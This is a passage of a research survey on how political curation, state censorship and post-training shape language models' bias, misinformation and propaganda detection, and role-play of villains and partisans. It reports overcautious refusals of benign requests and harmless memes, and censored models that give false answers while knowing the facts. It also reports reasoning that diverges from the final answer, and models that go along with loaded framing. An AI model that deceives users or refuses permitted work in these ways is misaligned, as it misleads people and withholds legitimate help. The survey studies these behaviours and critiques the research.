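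*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* suggests that a text's tone and content can affect a model's bias separately. Its researchers tried deleting toxic sentences, and also had a large language model rewrite them in clean language with the same meaning. Deletion reduced bias significantly, but rewriting reduced it surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. It's also possible that much of the bias was in what the sentences claimed, which the rewriting preserved.

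The 4chan posts are a partial exception, since a political board contains opinions as well as slurs. But Li and colleagues asked their models only whether a statement was toxic, not what the board's users believe, which arguments they find convincing, or how they would answer a critic. To test whether a model learns these things from text written by people who hold the views, researchers would have to vary the politics of the training text while keeping its tone much the same.

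## Politically weighted training text and the detection of hate, misinformation and propaganda

In a similar experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave a language model extra training on partisan writing with hateful passages removed, then measured how well it detected hate speech and misinformation. The model was RoBERTa, released in 2019, which has about 125 million parameters and learns by filling in hidden words. Its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still relevant to the second premise, that text by critics and reporters can't replace text by adherents.

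### Partisan news and partisan Reddit

Feng and colleagues collected news articles and Reddit posts from the left, the centre and the right, creating six corpora of similar size. They used AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of outlets, for the news and existing lists of left-wing and right-wing forums for Reddit. The Reddit corpora were small, with roughly 35 million tokens from the left and 47 million from the right. RoBERTa had already been trained on a far larger and more mixed body of text, and the researchers added to that text without removing any of it.

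To check whether training had changed the models' political leanings, the researchers gave each model the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people on a social and an economic scale from −10 to 10. Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or from mildly authoritarian to mildly libertarian. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not make the models extreme.

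The team then fine-tuned plain RoBERTa and the four left or right versions to detect misinformation and hate speech. The misinformation data were 20,690 labelled examples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the hate speech dataset records which group each post targets. The first column of scores below is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true and false items, so guessing scores 50. Each outlet column is an unweighted average of the scores for five outlets.

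| Extra training text | Misinformation, all | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Hate against Black people | Hate against Christians | Hate against white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Left news | 88.61 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 89.93 | 87.82 | 86.22 |
| Left Reddit | 87.84 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 89.84 | 87.65 | 85.13 |
| Right news | 86.51 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 88.81 | 89.62 | 86.35 |
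| Right Reddit | 86.01 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 88.03 | 87.65 | 86.86 |

On hate speech overall, the five detectors scored within about a point of each other. No partisan corpus improved misinformation detection, and training on right-wing Reddit text lowered it by 2.8 points. Feng and colleagues didn't build detectors from the centre corpora, so it's hard to say how much of that drop comes from partisanship and how much from extra training on any narrow kind of text.

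Hate speech detection scores vary with the target. Detectors trained on left-wing text did better on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the one trained on right-wing news did better on hate against Christians. One exception is hate against men, where the detector trained on right-wing Reddit scored lowest, at 83.69, though one might have expected it to score highest.

The right-wing Reddit detector caught 87.4% of the hateful posts about Black people, more than any of the other three detectors. Its problem was false alarms, since 23.6% of the posts it flagged were harmless, compared with 17.6% for the left-wing news detector. This suggests that it wasn't blind to racism and had learned something about what racism looks like, though it had learned it badly.

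Both left-wing detectors found 74.1% of the hateful posts targeting Christians, while the right-wing ones found 81.7% (news) and 79.4% (Reddit). So the text that helped came from people likely to sympathise with Christians, and probably not from the people who write anti-Christian abuse. Feng and colleagues suggest using this deliberately, for example by training a detector of white-supremacist hate on communities that criticise white supremacy, but they didn't test the idea. If this works, text from a view's critics can replace text from its adherents, at least for recognition, and the second premise would be doubtful.

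### Strict with opponents, lenient with friends

Feng and colleagues describe the models as stricter with misinformation from the other political side and less sensitive to misinformation from their own. On items from right-leaning outlets, RoBERTa scored 91.2 when trained on left-wing news and 87.7 when trained on right-wing news. On items from left-leaning outlets, the version trained on right-wing news scored higher, at 88.6 compared with 87.0.

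Two of their examples show how this happened. In one false item, Donald Trump warned of a crime epidemic. Both right-wing detectors labeled it true, while both left-wing detectors labeled it false. Another false item, in which Bernie Sanders compared water bills in Flint and Burlington, fooled the left-wing detectors but not the right-wing ones.

This fits poorly with the worry about value-curated pretraining. The errors were concentrated on articles from the side the model was trained to favour, whereas they should be concentrated on the opponents' articles if partisan training made opponents incomprehensible. One explanation is that a model trained on many articles presenting a claim as fact comes to treat the claim as ordinary, and so is less likely to flag it. A developer who curates for favoured values should expect some of this skewed judgement, but a model could have it and still understand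 both sides perfectly well.

The pattern is weaker than the summary suggests. It is clear for the two detectors trained on news, but the two trained on Reddit differ by less than a point on either group of outlets. Some of the samples are also tiny. The scores for *National Review* are consistent with a test set of 27 articles, where one more mistake lowers accuracy by almost four points. Accuracy also combines false alarms and misses, so a higher score on opponents' articles might come from fewer false alarms rather than greater strictness.

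Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan detectors into an ensemble, which reached 90.88% accuracy on misinformation, compared with 88.61% for the best single partisan detector and 88.80% for plain RoBERTa. They take this as a sign that the models bring complementary perspectives. They may, but ensembles usually beat their members even when the members differ only by chance. If three detectors were each wrong 12% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about 4% of the time. The partisan ensemble was still wrong about 9% of the time, so chance differences between the detectors could explain its gain. The study compared the ensemble only with single models. A fair control would combine several detectors of the same leaning, or several copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned with different random seeds.

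The larger limitation is that all these models started from RoBERTa's broad pretraining, so the experiment can show the effect of upsampling one side's text but not the effect of leaving out the other side's.

### An encyclopedia under censorship

Censorship comes closer to removing views from training text, and China provides a natural experiment. The Chinese government has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on the mainland since 2015. The domestic alternative, Baidu Baike, has 16 times as many entries, but its staff review every edit before publication. On pages about politics and national leaders, they accept only government media as sources. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) reports that the site returned an error when the researchers tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement".

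Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word, 300 in this case, which an algorithm adjusts until words that appear together have similar lists. To see how favourably a corpus treats a word t, they took a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B and computed

s(t) = mean cos(t, a) − mean cos(t, b),

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and the cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way. For one test the positive words were synonyms of stability and prosperity, and the negative ones synonyms of chaos and decline, because Chinese state media contrast China and Western democracies in those terms.

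By this measure, Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia to democracy (by 0.50 standard deviations) and collective action (by 0.66), and more favourable to the Communist Party (by 1.05). In a second test, which used a general dictionary of praise and blame, the gap for democracy remained but the 0.62 gap for freedom disappeared.

The most relevant result concerns 18 people whom the Party denounces, mostly activists and dissidents. Baidu Baike's embeddings associated them with bad things when tested with the propaganda words, as one would expect of a censored encyclopedia, but the association was reversed with the general dictionary. Yang and Roberts think the likely reason is that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their embeddings to show any strong relationship. Wikipedia, though much smaller, had more pages linking to two thirds of them.

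The censorship seems to have slanted the embeddings on subjects where the state promotes its own account, and made them vague on subjects it deletes. Only the vagueness resembles a failure of understanding, and it is harder to study by this method because Yang and Roberts could compare only words that appear in both vocabularies. They had to drop six target words, and any name that the censors had removed completely would have been excluded from the test.

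They then trained three kinds of classifier to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, using the same labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly differed. The best classifier scored 82.84% with Baidu Baike, the censored corpus, and 81.60% with Wikipedia. But the classifiers made different errors. Those using Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively, than those using Wikipedia. For example, one classifier marked "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative with Baidu Baike and positive with Wikipedia.

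Average accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. But the skew was smaller in better classifiers. For headlines about freedom, the best classifier's skew was about a third the size of the simplest one's.

Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopedias have different editors and readers, and fear of punishment affects who contributes and what they write, as well as what reviewers delete. Word embeddings are also much simpler than language models, since they give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. A modern language model trained on only a few articles that name a dissident can still use an article about that person in its prompt.

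### State media in ordinary web text

Roberts and Yang later worked on *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that examined current language models. The team first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn largely from the web, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those domains.

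The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text. The first contained news articles that the government had scripted. The second contained other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates. The third was a random sample of the remaining web text. Each version then received the same kind of post-training in English. This design is better than the RoBERTa one because the second set controls for subject matter and the third for extra training in Chinese.

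All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on web text. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

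These tests measured favourability. Waight and colleagues didn't ask the model trained on scripted news to explain why a critic would call China an autocracy, or to recognise a critic's argument. Like Feng and colleagues, they added text without removing any. Their results are strong evidence that pretraining text changes which account a model gives first, but they don't show whether the model can still give the other account.

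Another of their experiments suggests that it often can. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and had research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked each language about equally often. The same model could therefore give a more flattering account or a more critical one, depending partly on the language of the question. This is a problem for people who ask only in Chinese, who may never see the critical account even though the model can produce it.

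The pattern extends to other countries and newer models. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to favour the government when asked in the national language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

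### Missing text and trained silence

The effect of missing training text is hard to isolate in models from Chinese developers, because the developers also train models to avoid certain subjects, and the results can look identical from the outside. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, and the differences shrank when the questions were less sensitive. The errors could come either from ignorance or from post-training that taught the models to give false answers.

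Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether censored models never learned the facts or learned them but don't state them. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and collected over 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family often gave false answers but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, which would be very unlikely if the facts had been absent from their training. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

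This is strong evidence against the third premise, that poor performance shows missing ability, at least for these models and subjects. It doesn't show how common such hidden knowledge is, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers, which makes knowledge more likely to turn up. No method they tried removed every false answer, and some of the remaining ones may concern things the models never learned. Their questions were also about facts, and a model that can recount what happened in Tiananmen Square may still be unable to reconstruct how the students there argued among themselves.

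Other audits also point to suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers with the answers themselves. The two diverged most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation. When material appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model can't have left it out through ignorance.

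*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports experiments on ten models, changing one feature of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or invented country. Refusals depended more on whether the request might lead to collective action than on whether it was for or against the government, so even requests about peaceful pro-government rallies drew refusals. The models could tell criticism from organising but still refused some plain criticism, so the problem was a crude refusal policy and not a failure of recognition.

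Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They looked for outright refusals and for answers that left out or played down important facts. They found widespread censorship, not only in the Chinese models, and it was mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. The censorship usually took one of these two forms, rarely both.

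Many of the same researchers had earlier measured models' opinions rather than their omissions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt. Chinese models answering in Chinese were much less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and human rights activists than American models answering in English. The results don't show how much of this comes from pretraining text and how much from later training. The researchers also checked that each description broadly matched the person's Wikipedia summary, so models could disagree about a person's merits while roughly agreeing on who the person was.

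### How much political text a model reads, and when

Outside a few censored subjects, a typical corpus contains plenty of text from both political sides, though in unequal amounts. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured this for OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training data. They sampled documents from four stages of training and had another language model label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

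| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Post-training on example conversations | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Post-training on preferences | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

On news articles with human labels, the labelling model had an F1 score of only 71%, averaged over the three classes. Still, texts it labelled left outnumbered those it labelled right at every training stage, by the widest margin in post-training.

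This bears on the fifth premise, that curation as practised is heavy enough to matter. The pretraining corpus is 22.4 terabytes, so if right-leaning documents are of average length, they total about 300 gigabytes. A model trained on that much conservative writing has plenty of adherent text. The three-to-one imbalance may affect which views the model expresses by default, but it is far from excluding one side.

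The kind of right-wing text that remains after filtering may be a bigger concern than the amount. Right-leaning documents in the pretraining data included text from established publications such as *National Review* and *The Telegraph*, and from online communities such as FreeRepublic. The midtraining data, which the developers had selected for quality, kept about the same share of right-leaning documents, but these came almost entirely from blogs. Prominent sources included the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, both of which Ceron and colleagues describe as fundamentalist Christian resources. The left-leaning midtraining documents included text from major newspapers and Wikipedia. A model trained on this selection could learn a skewed picture of conservatives, even though nobody had set out to filter for politics.

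Ceron and colleagues also compared the stance of the training data with the stance of the finished models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents in support, S, and in opposition, O, and computed

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 to 1. Across the issues, the average correlation with the models' own positions was 0.90. It was already 0.88 for the pretraining data and the model before post-training, so they conclude that political leanings probably form early. That is plausible, but eight issues are few, and the datasets from different stages took similar positions on half of them. The correlation therefore can't show which stage was responsible.

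They suggest that developers might reduce political bias by removing heavily politicised text from pretraining. This would be a very broad form of value-curated pretraining, and it would turn the mild imbalance in their table into the near-absence of political text that raises the worry about understanding. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a model would understand politics.

### A new politics from 200 answers about economics

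A small amount of later training can move a model's political leanings a long way, even if they form early. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 openly partisan answers about a single topic, and the models' stance shifted on unrelated topics too. Even 100 answers had an effect.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that fine-tuning data can shift a model's political leaning without being openly political. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers separately. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers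 on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 for one political end to 1 for the other. The right-leaning set moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.168 to the left. Answers about everyday matters such as holiday plans also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as those about jigsaw puzzles, barely changed.

Giving GPT-4.1 a few of the same answers as examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics, but much less of it on other topics. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Part of the effect remained when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data.

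The economics answers contained nothing about prisons or pollution, yet GPT-4.1's responses on those subjects moved in a consistent direction. The model must already have associated certain views on taxes with certain views on crime, and it can only have learned those associations in earlier training. The result is therefore indirect evidence that, before fine-tuning, the model had learned which views each political camp tends to hold, whatever its own default leaning.

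Part of that map is superficial. Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road. Across all questions about physical direction, they chose options like "right" and "clockwise" about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for the left-leaning ones. An association between two meanings of "right" isn't political understanding, and some of the broader shift could come from similarly superficial associations.

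It is unclear whether the fine-tuned models lost anything. Apart from one trained on false claims about food safety, they stayed within a percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. That rules out general damage, but Graham and colleagues didn't test whether a model that had moved right could still recognise or explain left-wing arguments. Their method could help to test whether leaving one side's writing out of pretraining stops a model from understanding that side. If such a model were fine-tuned on the same 200 answers, a coherent shift towards the missing side would suggest that it had learned the outlook from other sources, while an incoherent shift would suggest that the fine-tuning had little to draw on.

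### Recognising persuasion

Propaganda needn't contain hate or false statements, so detecting it is a separate task. In the usual propaganda benchmarks, a model reads a news article and marks passages that use a device from a fixed list, such as loaded language, name-calling or an appeal to fear. In manipulation benchmarks, it typically reads a conversation and judges whether one speaker is manipulating the other, and by what means. Both test whether a model recognizes techniques, but it can learn to spot loaded language without knowing why a particular audience finds it moving. Models do badly when asked about that directly, as shown by their near-chance predictions of what changed minds on ChangeMyView.

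Scores on these benchmarks don't settle whether curation harms detection, because the models compared differ in size, architecture and post-training as well as in training text. A related task gives some idea of what models can do after training on an ordinary corpus. Without special training for the task, Llama 3.3 70B, the labelling model that Ceron and colleagues used, scored 71% on news articles and 72% and 73% on two sets of speeches from the US Congress. Smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored about 15 points lower on unfamiliar kinds of text. When a similar model identified documents' positions on particular issues, its score ranged from 83% on migration to 53% on law and order. Recognition of political positions is therefore uneven even without deliberate curation, so a fair test would need to compare curated and uncurated models issue by issue.

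A model can also recognise a persuasive device and still be swayed by it. *Framing the Narrative* put loaded assumptions into questions, for instance by mentioning either the strain that immigration puts on public services or its contribution to growth. Across ten models, the difference between the two framings averaged 1.14 points on a five-point scale. Swapping only the contested terms produced a difference of 0.74 points. The models' answers moved in the direction of the framing, so they had evidently learned which words and assumptions belong to each side. But they used this knowledge to go along with the framing, whereas a content moderator needs a model that points it out.

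No study appears to have varied the political content of pretraining text and then tested the detection of propaganda techniques or manipulation. The misinformation experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest, but it used a small model already trained on text from both sides. A direct test would train otherwise identical models from scratch, some without one side's writing and others without an equal amount of unrelated text. It would measure missed propaganda and false alarms separately for each side, because an average over both could hide the kind of skew that Feng and colleagues found.

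## Whether models can portray and anticipate people whose values they were trained against

Predicting what a propagandist will write next is harder than detecting propaganda, because the model has to simulate the propagandist rather than only judge a given text. Recent assistants are noticeably worse at playing unpleasant people than pleasant ones. According to the third premise, failures like this show missing ability, not unwillingness. Role-play is a good way to test that premise, since actors routinely say things they don't believe.

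### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built the Moral RolePlay benchmark from a large collection of scenes from fiction. A language model sorted the characters into four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level. The researchers gave each model they tested a character's profile and a scene, and told it to continue the scene as an expert actor playing that character.

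| Moral level | Share of portrayals in the source collection | Mean fidelity in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

To score a performance, another language model listed the places where the character behaved out of character and gave each a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

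S = 5 − 0.5 D − 0.1 Dₘ + 0.15 T,

where D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer part has more chances to go wrong.

One character the models played was Maeve, a scheming fairy queen who wants to get into a rival's tower. When Claude Opus 4.1 played her in its reasoning mode, the rater deducted 5 points because she gave away valuable information for too little in return and 3 because she snarled and raged. Yi and colleagues don't give the number of turns for this example, but if she spoke six times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, lost only 4 points, for one reckless provocation, and would score 3.5 with the same six turns.

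Under the formula, one extra penalty point lowers a character's score by 0.5 or 0.6, and the average gap between paragons and villains is 0.59. The typical villain was therefore portrayed worse by about one minor slip, a small difference but one that is consistent across models.

The kind of mistake is more worrying than the average score. In the original story, Maeve tries seduction and disguise, but in Claude's version she trades insults with her rival, who threatens to send her back in pieces. Yi and colleagues describe replacing manipulation with open aggression as a common failure. A model that does this would portray the author of a polite extremist pamphlet as far too rude.

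Negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41 points) than neutral (3.23) or positive ones (3.16). Of the typically villainous traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest penalties among villains, at about 3.5 points each. But loyal paragons lost 3.43 points, slightly more than manipulative villains (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), and Francis Begbie, the violent thug of *Trainspotting*, lost only 1.29. Each character has several traits, so a trait's average also reflects the other traits that tend to accompany it.

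General chat ability did not reliably predict how well a model played villains. Yi and colleagues compared their results with Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth in Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in reasoning mode tied for first in Arena but ranked 14th of 18 at playing villains. Explicit reasoning didn't help either. Seven models that can run with or without it averaged 2.59 for villains without it and 2.57 with it.

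### Why egoists are hard

Yi and colleagues blame models' weaker portrayals of villains on safety alignment, the post-training that makes models honest, helpful and unwilling to do harm. They note that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked low at playing villains. But the Claude models lost less than some others between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, where most of the drop in scores occurs. Scores there fell by 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3-Max and 0.56 for Grok 4. The study can't identify the cause because it compared finished models from different companies and varied neither their training data nor their post-training.

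Fidelity drops most when the characters become egoists, even though egoists are more common in the source collection than moral paragons. Scarcity in that collection therefore doesn't explain the drop, although villains are rare there and people worried about curation might suggest that models have read too little about bad people. The collection isn't what the models were pretrained on, but it gives a rough idea of how often fiction features each type.

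Egoists may also be hard for anyone to play, because a manipulative character wants one thing and says another, and the performer has to keep track of both. Without scores for human writers on the same scenes, it's difficult to tell how much of the drop is specific to language models.

Using a language model as judge adds another uncertainty. A judge with a crude idea of manipulation could hide failures by accepting crude manipulation, or it could mark a subtle villain as inconsistent. Machine judges disagree on delicate material. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders of political even-handedness on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

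### Telling missing ability from withheld ability

Researchers can distinguish missing ability from unwillingness by asking a model to choose between answers instead of writing one, or by testing it before post-training, as discussed above. A third way is to measure how much further training the model needs to regain the ability, as researchers have done for whole subjects removed from a model.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, wrote profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open models act out scenes with three characters each. All five models did worse with immoral characters. For one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, they also compared two post-training checkpoints, from before and after preference training (direct preference optimisation).

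| OLMo 3.1 32B | Fidelity to moral characters | Fidelity to immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 |

The gap before preference training was small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards, fidelity to immoral characters had fallen by almost half. Both checkpoints come from the same pretrained model, so missing pretraining text can't explain the difference. Scores for storyline quality rose for both kinds of character, so a general decline in storytelling can't explain it either.

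In two other models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, Jun and colleagues recovered much of the fidelity to immoral characters by changing how the models generated text, without retraining them. The models could evidently portray these characters more faithfully than they normally did. Fidelity rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small, close to their scores for moral characters.

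This is the best evidence so far against the third premise, but the prompt included a profile of about 600 words that spelled out each character's goals and morals. Preference training could have made the model less likely to follow such a profile, so the result leaves open how much the model had learned about people of that kind. Fidelity fell most steeply for goals and morals, and hardly at all for traits such as extraversion. It also made little difference whether the characters came from well-known films and series or were newly invented, so pretraining on text about a character gave no reliable advantage once the prompt included a full profile.

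GPT-4o was the judge in this study too. Jun and colleagues checked the main results and the recovery with human raters, whose ratings showed the same trends. GPT-4o also gave the immoral characters higher scores when they became more faithful to their profiles, whereas a preference for nice characters should have lowered those scores.

However, training does not explain all of the moral gap. Immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write. When the researchers rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, scores in the multi-turn scenes fell by about 20 points, but rewriting immoral profiles as moral ones raised scores by only 2 to 3 points. If a character's morality were all that mattered, the two changes should have been closer in size.

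### Explaining a slur and repeating it

A model can fail at recognition or generation independently, so comparing the two requires some care. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models explained 53 Bangla slurs and their closest English equivalents. Bangla is a useful case because most safety training is in English. The researchers recorded whether each explanation was right, which they call comprehension, and whether the answer repeated the slur, which they count as a failure of containment.

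The models explained 96.98% of the English slurs correctly and 89.06% of the Bangla ones. They repeated the slur 92.83% of the time in both languages. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models explained 94.72% of the Bangla slurs correctly, but they also repeated the slur more often, 96.23% of the time. If restraint depended on understanding how offensive a word is, the models should have repeated slurs less often as their understanding improved.

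The measure of restraint is harsh, since it is hard to explain a word without writing it. Repetition was also above 90% in every one of these conditions, which left little room for it to vary. Habib and colleagues therefore show that a model's restraint is a bad guide to its comprehension, but they show less clearly that the two are independent.

Refusals can make a model look unable to recognise something when it has only declined to answer. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini memes from a dataset in which the meaning often depends on picture and caption together. Of 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals. A moderation system would miss any hateful memes among those refused if it treated them all as "not hateful", and would remove many harmless jokes if it treated them all as "hateful".

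To find what had triggered the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent each of the 144 pictures again without its caption. The model refused 72 of them, including a photo of Hitler and a common meme of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. It accepted the other 72, and the researchers concluded that the captions had caused the original refusals of those pictures. They never sent the captions alone, so the combination of picture and caption may have caused some of those refusals.

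These refusals are evidence of a filter that ignores context, but they don't show that GPT-4o mini understood the memes it refused. Its accuracy on the rest is also unclear. The study's stated accuracy is based on the 343 memes the model judged, but the published table of right and wrong answers totals 487.

Questionnaires avoid part of this problem, because a model can describe a person's values without writing anything abusive. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 filled in a standard questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a fanatical preacher obsessed with purity. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, even when loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. The models could tell in outline what such people value, but choosing numbers on a scale is much easier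 than holding a conversation as the preacher.

### Standing in for political opponents

The ideological Turing test is the natural test of whether a model can speak for political opponents. Anthropic trains Claude to pass one, according to Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*. Nobody seems to have published a version in which human adherents try to distinguish a model's answers from those of people on their own side, so the evidence comes from looser comparisons.

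Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had GPT-4o play a typical Republican or Democrat and compared its answers to six questions about environmentally friendly shopping with those of 500 real partisans. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and GPT-4o's Republican scored 3.08. Real Democrats averaged 4.15 and GPT-4o's Democrat scored 4.58. GPT-4o exaggerated the views of both parties.

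The same study shows why a human comparison matters, since whether GPT-4o understood a party better than its opponents did depended on the party. Democrats guessed that Republicans cared much less about the environment than they do, with an error of 1.49 standard deviations against GPT-4o's 0.61. Participants guessed the other side's views more accurately after talking to the simulated opponent for ten minutes, but Republicans had judged Democrats fairly well even before that, with an error of 0.24 standard deviations against GPT-4o's 0.56.

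Models can also argue an assigned position effectively. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which instructing a model to argue one side of an issue moved voters' attitudes by over 10 percentage points compared with an ordinary conversation. Voters moved less when the model argued against their own party. A model that didn't understand a side's arguments would probably fail to persuade voters, though persuading people outside a group is different from passing for a member of it.

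Sometimes a model portrays opponents badly because it is too polite. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to play partisans who disagree with the person they are talking to, and the model was too accommodating without extra instructions. This seems to be a habit from post-training, and a few sentences in the prompt were enough to counter it.

### Caricatures that come from the prompt

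A caricature can also come from how researchers describe a person. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned respondents to a large American election survey into characters for a simulated social network. They described each character as loving any politician or group the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and as hating any rated 10 or less. The characters then sorted themselves almost completely by party.

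When Michailidis and colleagues removed the explicitly partisan statements from the character descriptions but kept each character's ideology and most important issues, ties between the parties rose to nearly the level found in real Twitter networks. Adding non-political interests did not reduce polarisation. The researchers suggest that a survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, whereas a model acts on every line of the description. The real networks consisted of legislators and unusually political users, so they are only a rough benchmark. Still, changing a few sentences removed much of the exaggeration, which would be surprising if the models had learned nothing about how ordinary partisans behave.

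Bigger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when seven open models were given invented personas, the larger ones shifted more widely and towards more polarised positions.

### Describing a group and speaking as its members

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained and post-trained models more directly. It uses 59 economic questions from a Pew survey and covers the American public as a whole and six groups, including Republicans, Democrats, the very liberal and the very conservative. In one task, the model gave many interview answers as individual members of a group, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, it directly estimated what share of the group would choose each answer.

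They measured error as total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the true share choosing answer i and qᵢ is the model's. If a group splits 60 to 40 and the model says 50 to 50, the distance is 0.1. Giving all four answers equal shares would produce an average error of 0.271 on these questions.

| Model | Interviews, pretrained | Interviews, post-trained | Estimates, pretrained | Estimates, post-trained |
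|---|---|---|---|---|
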